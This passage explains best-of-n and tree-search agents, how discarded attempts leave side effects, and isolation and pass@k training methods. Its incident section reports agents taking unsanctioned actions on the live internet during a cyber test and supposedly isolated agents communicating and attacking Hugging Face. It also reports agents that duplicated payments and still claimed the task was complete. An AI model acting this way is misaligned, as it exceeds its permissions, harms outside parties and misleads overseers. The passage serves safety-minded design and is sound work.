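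In training, Li and colleagues treat one complete search as one attempt. They run eight searches per task and score each 1 or 0 according to its final result. No reward depends on the shape of the tree. Apart from penalties for specific errors, such as invalid commands, every output in a search gets the same advantage. Training can therefore make a failed branch more likely if the whole search succeeds. This makes sense when the branch's evidence helped, but it also rewards branches that contributed nothing.

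Li and colleagues compared the trained system with ReAct, which keeps all its work in one continuous record, and FoldAgent, which hands subtasks to temporary branches and keeps only their reports.

| System after training | Research questions, pass@1 | Research questions, pass@8 | Software tasks, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 41.5% | 56.0% | Not compared |
| FoldAgent | 42.8% | 55.3% | 43.3% |
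| TreeFlex | 48.8% | 66.0% | 54.9% |

Neither baseline searches a tree in a fixed order, such as breadth-first, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of letting the model choose its branches from the benefit of having saved branches at all. On software tasks, part of the gap came from FoldAgent's prompt. Before training, a better prompt raised FoldAgent from 31.7% to 49.5%, close to TreeFlex's 51.1%, although training then lowered it to 45.2%.

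TreeFlex also uses more computation than a single ReAct attempt. On research questions, one tree search made about 30 calls to find or read documents, compared with about five for a ReAct attempt, and scored 48.8%. Five ReAct attempts with a majority vote used 27 calls and scored 44.0%. With a perfect verifier, however, eight ReAct attempts would succeed 56% of the time using about 43 calls, so independent attempts remain a strong option when a reliable test can pick the winner.

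The weakness of the ReAct attempts was that they kept opening the same documents. Eight attempts at a question together opened only 5.3 different documents on average and read 34% of the relevant ones, the same share as a single TreeFlex search.

More branching isn't always better. In Li and colleagues' experiments on software tasks, training reduced the share of searches that returned to an earlier node from 43% to 12%, while the success rate rose by 3.8 percentage points. They trained each version only once and used small models, so larger ones might behave differently.

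### What one branch should do

A branch should test its most doubtful assumption early. Suppose a fix has two steps, and both must work. One takes 10 minutes and fails 20% of the time, and the other takes 2 minutes and fails 50% of the time. Starting with the 2-minute step takes 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 minutes on average, because the branch can stop there half the time. The other order takes 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 11.6 minutes. When the steps are independent and can run in any order, the branch should start with the one that has the highest probability of failure per minute. Weitzman's searcher, by contrast, needs only one option to succeed and starts with the highest probability of success per dollar.

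The search as a whole should also try uncertain branches while it still has enough visits left to try a safe one afterward, as Weitzman's company did with its riskier technology. With two visits available for branches A and B, visiting B first and A only if B doesn't yield 10 gives the same average result as visiting both, 7.3, but uses only 1.67 visits on average. If only one visit remains and no result so far is better than 2, the search should choose A.

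Failing quickly requires a decisive test, such as running the one piece of code that the fix depends on. A low score from an unreliable scorer isn't enough, as the arithmetic puzzle shows. If the search prunes by score, a branch with an unusual idea should produce checkable evidence before the search drops it.

A failed branch should also record what it learned. In the earlier example, two independent copies searched for a bug that was in module A with probability 0.6 and otherwise in module B, and they found it at most 76% of the time. If the first branch instead inspects A and reports the result, the second can inspect B if A is clean, and the search always finds the bug.

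The report has to include how thorough the inspection was. Suppose the bug has a 60% chance of being in module A and a 40% chance of being in module B, and an inspection of the right module misses it 20% of the time, independently of earlier inspections. After a clean result in A, the chance that the bug is there falls to 23%, so the next branch should inspect B. If B also looks clean, the chance for A rises back to 60%, and the search should return to A. A report that said only "the bug is not in A" would steer the search away from the likelier module.

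## What happens when discarded attempts have acted on the world?

If five coding agents each work in their own copy of a program, the developer can delete four of the copies and nothing remains of those attempts. But if the agents share a live database, any record that a failed attempt deletes stays deleted even if the developer rejects the attempt's patch. A *side effect* is a change, such as this deletion, that outlasts the discarded attempt that made it.

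*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines side effects for the purpose of insuring agents. An action has a side effect if it changes something outside the agent, such as a ledger or a production system, and the agent can't undo the change by itself within agreed limits of time and cost. Payments, emails and database writes count, but the agent's private reasoning doesn't.

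### Benefits count once, but harm adds up

Let v be the value of an attempt's result and c the average harm from one attempt's side effects. The developer uses only the best result, but all n attempts can do harm, so the expected net value is

E[max v] − n·c,

where E[max v] is the expected value of the best attempt. The price of computation also grows with n, but the developer pays that herself. Side effects often harm other people, and c should include their losses.

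Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of causing an accident. Across 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If accidents tend to happen together, this chance is lower, but the expected number of accidents is still one. Rejecting the attempt that caused an accident doesn't reduce the harm.

Side effects limit how many attempts are worth making. In the earlier example, a working patch was worth $50, each attempt cost $2 and succeeded 20% of the time, and the best number of parallel attempts was eight. Suppose each attempt also has a 1% chance of deleting customer records that cost $400 to restore. This adds $4 to the expected cost of each attempt. Eight attempts now lose $6.39 on average, and the best number falls to three, which gains $6.40 on average.

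Side effects also limit how much risk each attempt should take. An attempt's result matters only if all the others fail, but its side effects matter either way. Suppose a success is worth $50, and a shortcut raises an attempt's chance of success from 20% to 30% but adds $1 of expected harm. For a lone attempt, the shortcut is worth 0.1 × $50 = $5, so the attempt should take it. With nine other attempts that each independently succeed 20% of the time, the shortcut is worth only 0.1 × 0.8^9 × $50 = $0.67, so the attempt should not take it.

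With graded work, side effects can reverse the earlier advice that more attempts favour more variance. Suppose scores are normal with a fixed mean, and an attempt's expected harm is a·σ², where σ is the standard deviation of its score and a is a constant. The best σ is then m(n)/(2an), where m(n) is again the expected highest of n standard normal draws. This is about 55% as large for ten attempts, and about 9% as large for 100, as it is for two.

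Even successful attempts can do harm if the task itself is to change something in the world. If five agents each try to book the same flight and each succeeds 80% of the time, the traveller gets four bookings on average and has to cancel three.

### A tree search that can't always go back

Side effects also interfere with tree search, which relies on returning to earlier states. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tree search for agents that use websites, distinguishes *temporary state*, such as the scroll position or an open menu, from *persistent state*, such as data on the server or cookies in the browser. It classifies any action that changes persistent state as *destructive*, even if the user wanted that action.

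WebOperator checks for destructive actions twice. Before an action, it flags most button clicks and any press of the Enter key, because these often submit a form. It doesn't flag scrolling, links or buttons with labels such as "back" and "search". After the action, it looks at the requests the browser sent, because POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change data on the server, while GET requests usually only retrieve it.

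The second check confirmed only about 37% of the actions that the first had flagged. A false alarm does little damage, because WebOperator postpones the action while it explores safer ones. Missing a destructive action is more serious, because the second check comes too late to prevent it.

After a confirmed destructive action, WebOperator marks all earlier states as invalid and makes the current state the new root of the tree. Suppose an agent saves a page with a lamp in the shopping basket and then places the order. The saved page no longer matches the server, where the basket is now empty, and repeating the steps from that page could buy a second lamp. Starting a new tree doesn't cancel the order, but it keeps the agent from planning as if the order had never happened.

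To return to an earlier state that is still valid, WebOperator repeats the necessary steps in a separate browser tab. It compares each page with the saved version and gives up if they differ.

On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites, WebOperator succeeded on 54.6% of tasks with OpenAI's older GPT-4o model. Two earlier tree searches with the same model reached 37.2% and 35.8%, but Dihan and colleagues took those figures from the original papers, which divided their search budgets differently. An agent without tree search had reached 53.0%.

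They also added the system's parts one at a time on a subset of 155 tasks:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Several candidate actions per step, no tree search | 54.8% |
| With basic tree search | 51.6% |
| With handling of destructive actions and direct jumps to saved pages | 51.6% |
| With a better rule for choosing the next action | 58.7% |
| With trial runs in a separate tab | 60.0% |

Basic tree search solved five fewer tasks than no search, and handling destructive actions didn't make up the difference. The improvement came with the new selection rule, which postpones destructive actions but also changes other priorities. With only 155 tasks, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The success rate also doesn't measure how much unwanted damage the search prevented, and preventing damage is the main reason to handle destructive actions.

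### Saved states and isolated copies

The simplest protection is to save the state before an attempt and restore it afterwards, as TreeFlex does with its nodes. Restoring one saved state isn't enough for parallel attempts, because they can interfere with each other while they run. For example, one agent might install a new version of a package while another is testing its patch.

Each attempt therefore needs its own workspace. *SwarmResearch* (2026) describes a system that gives every agent a separate branch and working folder in Git, a program that tracks versions of code. This protects the code, but it doesn't isolate the packages agents install or the settings they change outside the tracked files.

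*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a file system called BranchFS that offers broader protection. All attempts start from the same frozen folder. BranchFS copies a file into an attempt's private layer only when that attempt first changes it, so the other attempts still see the original. Because BranchFS copies nothing in advance, creating a workspace takes less than 350 microseconds whether the folder holds 100 files or 10,000.

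Wang and Zheng's software library has a best-of-n mode that runs the attempts, applies the changes from the highest-scoring one to the original folder and discards the rest. For small changes, this final step takes less than a millisecond, so the time it takes to copy files is rarely a good reason to let coding agents share a workspace. However, BranchFS doesn't undo network traffic or other external effects. They suggest holding these back until an attempt is selected, but leave that to future work.

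### Holding actions until after selection

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, present a system that does this. It handles a tool's actions in one of three ways:

| Type of action | During the attempt | If selected | If discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, such as a refundable booking | Carries it out | Keeps it | Cancels it, possibly for a fee |
| Can wait, such as a local file change | Stores the change | Applies it | Deletes the stored change |
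| Irreversible, such as an email | Holds it in a queue | Sends it | Deletes it from the queue |

Suppose several agents plan the same holiday and each finishes by emailing the traveller. Atomix lets them make real reservations but queues their emails. Once the selector picks a plan, Atomix sends that plan's email and cancels the other plans' reservations. Hotels still hold the extra bookings until then, and some may charge for cancelling them.

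In a test with 500 valid and 500 invalid emails, Atomix sent all the valid ones and none of the invalid ones. This result depends on correct labels, because if a developer labels an irreversible tool as reversible, Atomix runs it immediately.

Holding back actions also delays useful work. *SPECMEM* (2026) measures this delay in a simulation of agents that save time by carrying out predicted actions before confirming them. A discarded prediction here is like a discarded attempt. Without protection, the agents carried out 124 wrong irreversible actions. A rule that held back every action labelled unsafe reduced this to zero by design, but also delayed about 41 correct actions in each stream of 400. It still let about 214 safe actions run early. Holding back actions according to the model's confidence reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

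A queued email also can't get a reply. Atomix notifies the agent that the email is queued, which is enough if sending it is the last step. But an agent that has to negotiate a price can't continue without a real answer, so the selector has to judge the draft without knowing how the recipient would respond.

### What restoring a state can't reverse

A developer can restore a file exactly but cannot undo an email that someone has already read. *Parallax* (2026) proposes that agents save enough information to reverse their actions, but it promises reversal only within systems the operator controls. It recommends that a person approve irreversible actions outside those systems.

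People disagree about whether a refund reverses a payment. *Speculative Actions* (2025) accepts a refund as a repair when an agent has acted on a wrong prediction. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, counts a refunded second charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged. A refund does reduce c, but Li's rule seems better for counting side effects, since the refund can arrive after the customer has missed another payment.

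Stopping an attempt may not stop a payment it has already requested. Li studied agents whose requests to a simulated service timed out. In some cases, the service carried out the request 90 seconds later. Even strong models instructed to act exactly once created duplicates in 56% of these cases. They checked whether the action had happened, found no sign of it, and sent the request again before the first one took effect.

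An agent can prevent duplicate actions by attaching an *idempotency key*, a unique label, to a request. The service then carries out at most one request with that label. When Li made keys available for every action, the duplicate rate across the tested faults fell from 28% to 4%. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

Li studied repeated requests within one attempt, but parallel attempts could share a key too. The service would then charge the customer only once. However, it would accept the first request to arrive rather than the best one, so the customer could miss a better price found by a later attempt.

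A disclosed secret is harder still to take back. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a service failure. It reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them and prepares a message to the team. Each step looks reasonable, but the summary may reveal the key. The developer can replace the key, but she can't make people forget other confidential information.

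Cordon holds outgoing messages and tracks which earlier information influenced them. In 45 test workflows designed to break a rule, it stopped all 45 violations in time, while methods based on existing defences stopped 14. A check of request types like WebOperator's could miss a leaked secret, because even a GET request can contain one in its URL.

### Incidents in 2026

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests. According to its *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 runs on simulated networks, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

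AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the rate is weak evidence of how ordinary products behave. The most serious actions failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

If every run independently had a 10 in 122 chance of such behaviour, eight runs would have about a 50% chance of at least one unsanctioned action. This is only an illustration, because AISI's runs were neither equally risky nor independent. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs, and some agents found and used accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left online. Side effects can therefore make later attempts more dangerous, which the formula's constant c does not account for.

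In a larger incident in July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR warns that its data missed a small part of the activity.

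No published report appears to show that best-of-n selection caused either incident. AISI instead points to the agents' persistence, hard and sometimes misconfigured tasks, open internet access without dedicated monitoring, and the lack of an explicit instruction against such actions. But discarding a run's output would not have undone what the run did on the internet. The Hugging Face case shows that developers can't assume an agent is isolated just because they designed it to be.

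### Should attempts act live?

The best argument for letting attempts act live is that a copy of a system can't always show what would happen in the real one. A developer can copy her own database but not an airline's booking system or a customer's reaction to an offer. Even a good copy may differ from the real system in ways that matter, as the faulty simulators did in the robot study. AISI gave its agents internet access to measure what they could do under the same conditions as a human attacker.

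Isolation reduces the harm from n·c to at most c if only the selected attempt's changes reach the real system. The next table applies this to the customer-records example. It assumes that releasing a working patch carries the same $4 of expected harm as one live attempt, and that sequential attempts stop at the first success.

| | Best number of parallel attempts | One attempt at a time |
|---|---|---|
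| All attempts act live | $6.40 with three attempts | $20.00 |
| Only the selected patch goes live | $22.35 with seven attempts | $36.00 |

Isolation could make attempts less successful, for instance because the copy lacks some data. In this example, isolating parallel attempts is still better unless it lowers their success rate from 20% to about 8%. If the attempts have to act live, running them one at a time avoids much of the harm and also lets the developer stop after the first accident to find out what went wrong.

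The argument for live attempts is therefore strongest for particular steps, such as asking a supplier for a price. The developer can let one attempt ask and share the answer with the others, but hold all purchases until after selection. She also has to enforce these limits outside the model. After its incident, AISI decided to restrict network access more precisely, monitor tests as they run and require a reason for allowing internet access.

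For some actions, a failed attempt is unacceptable however the attempts are arranged. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) forbids agents to send an email or charge a card on an unconfirmed prediction, even when the expected value looks favourable, because its calculation includes the price of wasted computation but not the harm to others. A developer could in principle add that harm to c, but she rarely knows it well enough to justify sending ten emails to keep the best one.

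## How are models trained for their best attempt?

Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raises pass@1. A developer who plans to make eight attempts at each task and keep one that passes can train for pass@8 instead. The model still makes a group of attempts at each task and a verifier still checks them, but the amount of credit each attempt gets is different.

### The pass@k gradient

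On one task with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chain rule gives its gradient:

gradient of pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k − 1) × gradient of p.

The factor (1 − p)^(k − 1) is the familiar probability that all the other attempts fail, and the factor k appears because any of the k attempts could be the one that succeeds. These are the weights for k = 8:

| Success rate p | pass@8 | Weight | Chance that exactly one of eight succeeds |
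|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 7.5 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 5.6 | 28% |
| 0.125 | 66% | 3.1 | 39% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 1.7 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 3% |
| 0.9 | Almost 100% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Training for pass@1 gives every task a weight of 1. Training for pass@8 gives a task more weight than that if its success rate is below about 26%, and less if it is above. A task that the model solves half the time hardly counts, because eight attempts already solve it almost every time.

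Learning can be slow even when the weight is large, because a group of attempts may contain no success to reinforce. At p = 0.01, this happens in 92% of groups of eight.

In supervised fine-tuning on given solutions, the usual aim is to raise the logarithm of p. Ousherovitch and Tewari raise the logarithm of pass@k instead, which multiplies the usual training signal by

kp(1 − p)^(k − 1) / (1 − (1 − p)^k).

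For k = 8, this is 0.83 at p = 0.05 and 0.03 at p = 0.5. It never exceeds 1, so this version reduces the effort spent on easy tasks without increasing it on hard ones. On the MATH benchmark, a model trained this way for 64 attempts had a pass@64 of 67.6%, compared with 59.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points.

### Credit for making a difference

In reinforcement learning, the training program doesn't know p and sees only a group of scored attempts. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, give each attempt credit for what it adds to its group:

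credit = best score in the group − best score among the other attempts.

In a group of four with one success, the successful attempt gets a credit of 1 and the failures get 0. With two successes, no attempt gets credit, because the group would still have succeeded if either one had failed. With graded scores, only the best attempt gets credit, equal to its lead over the second best. If four essays score 60, 70, 75 and 90, the best one gets 15.

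A simpler method would reward every attempt with the group's best score. This gives the right gradient on average, but in a group with one success and three failures, it rewards the failures as much as the success, and this noise averages out only over many groups. Subtracting the best score among the other attempts from each attempt's reward removes much of the noise. It doesn't change the average gradient, because the amount subtracted doesn't depend on the attempt being rewarded.

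When attempts are scored right or wrong in groups of k, an attempt gets credit only if it is the group's only success. A group is most likely to have exactly one success when the success rate is 1/k, as in the table's row for p = 0.125. Training for pass@k therefore concentrates on tasks that the model solves about once per group.

Tang and colleagues also tried subtracting the group's average credit. With one success in four, the success then gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. This reduces noise further, but it changes the objective, because the average includes the attempt's own credit. They show that the new objective is the average best score after leaving out one attempt. For independent attempts this equals max@(k − 1), so groups of four train the model for pass@3. A developer who wants pass@4 can use groups of five.

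Tang and colleagues tested both versions on MATH with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and groups of four. As training progressed, both versions seemed to do slightly better than ordinary training. Tang and colleagues also report a significant improvement in pass@k on programming tasks.

### Making more attempts than k

Attempts rarely get credit if each group has exactly k of them. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) lets the model make n attempts and trains for any k up to n by averaging over every subset of k attempts.

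Suppose the model makes eight attempts, two of them succeed, and the developer is training for pass@4. Each successful attempt belongs to 35 subsets of four, and in 20 of them it is the only success. Its average credit over those subsets is therefore 20/35, or about 0.57. If the model had made only four attempts and two had succeeded, neither success would have received any credit.

The same averaging works for graded scores, where the objective is max@k. Walder and Karkhanis illustrate its effect on risk with a toy problem in which an attempt is a number x. The reward is x² if x is between 0 and 1, and zero otherwise, so the best attempts come as close to 1 as possible without exceeding it. The policy draws x from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and training changes only the mean.

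The best mean for a single attempt is about 0.86, and about 8% of attempts overshoot. When only the best of eight attempts counts, the best mean rises to about 0.97, and nearly 40% of attempts overshoot. The higher failure rate is worth accepting because at least one of the eight is likely to land just below 1.

Walder and Karkhanis also trained two language models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, for pass@k, with k = 1, 2, 4 and 8. On MATH, each model's pass@k was highest when it had been trained for that k, at all four values. For example, Gemma's pass@8 was 42.6% after training for pass@8 and 37.1% after training for pass@1. A developer who doesn't want to choose a single k can start with a large k and reduce it during training.

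### Making failures less likely

The credit rule that Walder and Karkhanis used in their experiments gives failures zero and successes zero or more, whereas ordinary training gives failures a negative advantage. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that credit which is never negative gives the right gradient on average but makes it noisier than necessary.

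The obvious remedy is to subtract the average credit of the other attempts. That would bias the gradient, because an attempt's own score affects the credit of the others. For example, if this attempt succeeds, another successful attempt is less often the only success in a subset. Takashiro and colleagues therefore recalculate the other attempts' credits as if this one had never existed, and subtract the average of those. They prove that the result equals

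average best score of subsets of k that include the attempt − average best score of subsets of k that exclude it.

A group must have at least k + 1 attempts so that k remain after one is excluded. The table compares the credit for a correct attempt and a wrong attempt in a group of eight. The last two columns use k = 4 and omit a constant factor common to both methods.

| Successes in eight | Ordinary: correct / wrong | Walder and Karkhanis: correct / wrong | Takashiro and colleagues: correct / wrong |
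|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 / −0.13 | 1 / 0 | 1 / −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.75 / −0.25 | 0.57 / 0 | 0.43 / −0.14 |
| 4 | 0.50 / −0.50 | 0.11 / 0 | 0.03 / −0.03 |
| 6 | 0.25 / −0.75 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The credits in the last column are the ordinary credits multiplied by one number per row: 1.14, 0.57, 0.06 and 0. Training for pass@4 therefore keeps the ordinary proportion between the credits for correct and wrong attempts, but gives more weight to groups with few successes.

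Developers can accidentally cancel out the multiplier if they divide the new credits by the credits' standard deviation, as group training commonly does with advantages. Every group that still has nonzero credits then receives ordinary training.

Takashiro and colleagues trained two models for max@2 and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. Their method improved average pass@256 over Walder and Karkhanis's method by 2.4% on Llama 3.2 3B and by 5.2% on Qwen2.5-Math 7B. On the Llama model, an indirect measure of the noise in the gradient was 77% lower at the end of training. Ordinary training remained competitive when the models had very few attempts at test time. A program could check the answers to all the tasks, so the results may not carry over to work with unreliable scores.

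### Training with the selector that will choose

The methods so far assume that the selector always finds the best attempt. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, also train models for a selector that makes mistakes. The model makes n attempts, a learned scorer picks one, and a reliable reward function then evaluates that attempt.

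If the pick is better than usual, training makes it more likely and makes attempts the scorer would have ranked above it less likely. If the pick is worse, training does the reverse. Over time, the model should produce fewer outputs that fool the scorer. Ordinary training on the scorer's ratings could encourage such outputs.

In tests with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on MATH, training with a learned scorer as the selector raised the accuracy of best-of-32 with that scorer from 26.8% to 30.8%. Models trained with the true reward as the selector improved less on this measure, but one of them raised pass@32 from 60.0% to 67.0%. Training with the learned scorer didn't significantly improve pass@32. A developer should therefore train with the selector she will use.

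For a perfect verifier, Chow and colleagues derive a version that learns only from correct attempts that best-of-n returned. Its weight is the same as the supervised one above. The weight doesn't have to amplify hard tasks because the selection already does. When only 5% of attempts are correct (p = 0.05), best-of-8 returns a correct one 34% of the time.

Training for pass@k also makes a verifier's errors more damaging. For example, the earlier test suite accepts 5% of wrong patches. If the model fixes a bug in only 1% of attempts, the tests accept about 6% of attempts, so training treats the bug as a task with p = 0.06 and gives it a weight of about 5 for k = 8. But 83% of the accepted patches are wrong. For a bug that the model fixes in half of its attempts, only 5% of accepted patches are wrong, but the weight is about 0.04. Training therefore gives the most weight to tasks where an accepted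 patch is least likely to be correct, unless the developer checks accepted patches on those tasks more carefully.

### A weight that tolerates failure

Ousherovitch and Tewari propose a simpler rule for graded scores. They multiply each attempt's ordinary advantage by

n·L^(n − 1),

where L is the share of attempts that score lower. For n = 8, the weight is 7.5 for an attempt that beats 99% of others, 3.8 for one that beats 90%, and 0.06 for one that beats half. An attempt that beats only 10% has a weight of less than one millionth.

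Ordinary training makes such a bad attempt much less likely next time, but this weight almost removes that penalty. Ousherovitch and Tewari conclude that the objective permits failures, provided the outputs vary enough to include one with a high reward. This does not make risk good in itself, since a low-scoring output still gets no positive credit.

The rule only approximates the exact credit for max@k, which depends on how far an attempt beats the best of the others. The rule instead combines the attempt's rank with its distance from the group's average. It also needs an estimate of L from a small group, and Ousherovitch and Tewari warn that gradients of this kind can be very noisy.

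One test of best-of-n training used ProtGPT2, a model that generates protein sequences. The reward depended on how hydrophobic (water-repelling) a sequence was, on a scale where 0.35 gave a moderate reward, 0.5 a heavy penalty and 0.75 the highest reward. With ordinary training, the model settled at 0.35 because slightly more hydrophobic sequences did worse. Best-of-n training made the sequences more varied, and some reached the highest reward at 0.75. The best of eight sequences had an average reward of 12.1 when the model had trained for n = 8, compared with 6.5 after ordinary training.

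The experiment suits best-of-n unusually well, because a policy that improves only in small steps has to pass through the penalty to reach the better peak. The reward was also a formula, so a high score didn't mean the protein would work in a laboratory.

### Rewarding variety directly

None of these methods rewards variety itself. If one attempt solves a task, a second attempt that solves it differently adds nothing to pass@k. Training for pass@k can still make attempts more varied, but only because it puts more weight on tasks that the usual approach fails to solve.

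Tang and colleagues' credit rule works for any score that a developer can give to a whole set of attempts. She could, for instance, score a set by the number of *different* correct approaches in it. Suppose four attempts include two correct solutions by approach A, one correct solution by approach B and one wrong answer. This original example scores every possible pair and compares three ways to give credit:

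| Attempt | pass@2, credit for contribution | Variety score, credit for contribution | Variety score, shared credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each solution by approach A | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| The solution by approach B | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| The wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Pass@2 rewards all three correct solutions equally. The variety score gives a higher reward to the solution that uses approach B because that solution always adds something new to a pair, while a solution that uses approach A adds nothing when its partner also uses A.

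Shared credit gives each attempt the average of its pairs' full scores. The wrong answer gets 1 because all its partners are correct. Subtracting the average of all four credits leaves 0 for each solution by approach A, +0.33 for the one by approach B and −0.33 for the wrong answer, so training still discourages the wrong answer. Over many groups, shared credit and credit for contribution push the model in the same direction. In a single group, shared credit depends more on an attempt's partners and is easy to misread as a reward for failure.

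The choice of score matters more than how the training program divides it. Suppose the developer multiplies the share of correct attempts by the number of different approaches, including wrong ones. Two correct solutions by approach A score 1 × 1 = 1. One correct solution by A and one wrong attempt by B score 0.5 × 2, also 1. The wrong attempt doesn't lower the score because it uses a different approach, so the model could learn to produce useless variety. Counting only approaches that lead to a correct solution avoids this.

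Training also needs a judge to decide whether two approaches really differ. If the judge mistakes a reworded method for a new one, the model can earn credit by rewording.

### Is pass@k a good objective at all?

Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that pass@k is useful for diagnosing a model but unsuitable as a training objective. Yu first notes that, on any one task, the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of pass@1 multiplied by a positive number, so it gives the model no new direction to search in.

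The weight also seems to help least on very hard tasks, where help is most needed. It is close to k on those tasks, but if no attempt succeeds, the program estimates a gradient of zero, and multiplying by the weight doesn't change that. On an easy task the weight approaches zero, so training does little to make the model more reliable.

Yu also argues that a group of attempts will rarely include a kind of solution the model hasn't found yet. If each attempt produces that kind with probability below ε, a group of k attempts includes it less than about kε of the time, which is less than one group in a hundred when ε = 0.001 and k = 8. Meanwhile, training keeps making the known kind more likely, so Yu recommends methods that explicitly encourage exploration.

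On hard tasks, a model learns nothing from a group of eight failures, whether it is trained for pass@8 or, as in ordinary training, for pass@1. When one of the eight attempts is a rare success, the model learns more from it if trained for pass@8. Pass@k is therefore a poor substitute for exploration, but it is no worse an objective than pass@1 on these tasks.

The claim that pass@k offers no new direction is true of each task separately. But a model trains on many tasks with the same parameters, so changing the tasks' weights can reverse the overall direction. In the earlier example, the bug reports are identical, and the bug is in module A with probability 0.6 and otherwise in module B. Suppose the model currently inspects A with probability 0.8. Ordinary training pushes it further towards A, because A is right more often.

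For pass@2, bugs in A have a weight of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 and bugs in B have a weight of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The push towards A is now 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the push towards B is 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64. Training therefore moves the model towards B and stops at the best policy for two attempts, which inspects A with probability 0.6.

*POPE* (2026) describes a related problem called *ray interference*, in which improving on tasks the model already solves can make correct attempts at other tasks even rarer. Training for pass@8 might reduce this interference, since it soon stops improving the model on the solved tasks, but it can't produce a first success on the others.

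Whether the vanishing weight on easy tasks is a defect depends on how the developer will use the model. If she will always make eight attempts and has a reliable verifier, raising the success rate per attempt from 50% to 90% improves her overall success rate by less than half a percentage point. If users will see only one attempt, the improvement is 40 points. The argument about undiscovered solutions has a similar limit. If the known kind of solution always solves a task, the model loses nothing on that task by ignoring the second kind, although it may need the second kind on another task.

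Earlier experiments also give reason not to reject pass@k training entirely. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) used pass@k directly as the training reward and reported continuing gains in pass@k without harm to pass@1. It attributed this to the two objectives having a similar direction, a property Yu later treated as a weakness. Takashiro and colleagues' results, published after Yu's paper, also show an advantage over ordinary training at moderate and large numbers of attempts.

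Yu's use of pass@k as a diagnostic is still sensible, and it can help a developer decide whether to train for pass@k. A low pass@1 with a high pass@k means the model can produce correct answers but rarely does, so reinforcement learning has some correct answers to reinforce. If hundreds of attempts all fail, changing how much each attempt counts in training won't help, and the developer first needs easier tasks, hints or worked solutions.

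## What does this training do to a single attempt?

Training a model for the best of several attempts can make each single attempt less reliable. Barakat and colleagues trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, for pass@8. They repeated the training five times, each time with a random set of 2,000 problems from the MATH benchmark. At five points in each run, they tested the model with 32 attempts at each of 500 other problems. These are the averages:

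| Training step | pass@1 | pass@8 | Angle between the two gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | 88° |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | 94° |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 99° |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | 98° |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | 104° |

Over the whole run, pass@8 rose by 1.65 percentage points and pass@1 fell by 2.4, each with a margin of error of about half a point. The last column gives the angle between the direction that raises pass@1 fastest and the direction that raises pass@8 fastest. Barakat and colleagues report the cosine of this angle, which fell from +0.03 to −0.25. A small step in the pass@8 direction raises pass@1 if the angle is below 90° and lowers it if the angle is above 90°. The average angle was already above 90° at step 125.

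The experiment compares the model only with its own starting point, not with a copy trained the same way for pass@1, so other features of the training may have caused some of the decline. Still, the angles suggest that the pass@8 objective was at least partly responsible. The experiment also covers only one small model and one kind of task.

### Why progress on hard problems can harm easy ones

Average pass@1 can fall while average pass@8 rises, even though the two always rise or fall together on any single problem. Suppose training lowers a model's success rate from 95% to 90% on nine easy problems and raises it from 2% to 10% on one hard problem. Average pass@1 falls from 85.7% to 82.0%. Average pass@8 rises from 91.5% to 95.7%, because eight attempts still solve the easy problems almost every time.

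The easy problems can get worse because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Let g(x) be the gradient of the success rate on problem x. A small training step of size η along g(x) changes the success rate on another problem y by about

η × (g(x) · g(y)).

The dot product g(x) · g(y) is positive if the two gradients are less than 90° apart and negative if they are more than 90° apart. Barakat and colleagues call this effect *prompt interference*. When the dot product is negative, improving the model's performance on one problem makes it worse on the other.

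To see how interference affects the averages, let G be the gradient of average pass@1, and define the *agreement* of problem x as a(x) = g(x) · G. Training on a problem with negative agreement lowers average pass@1. Since pass@k training multiplies each problem's gradient by a weight w(x), which is larger for harder problems,

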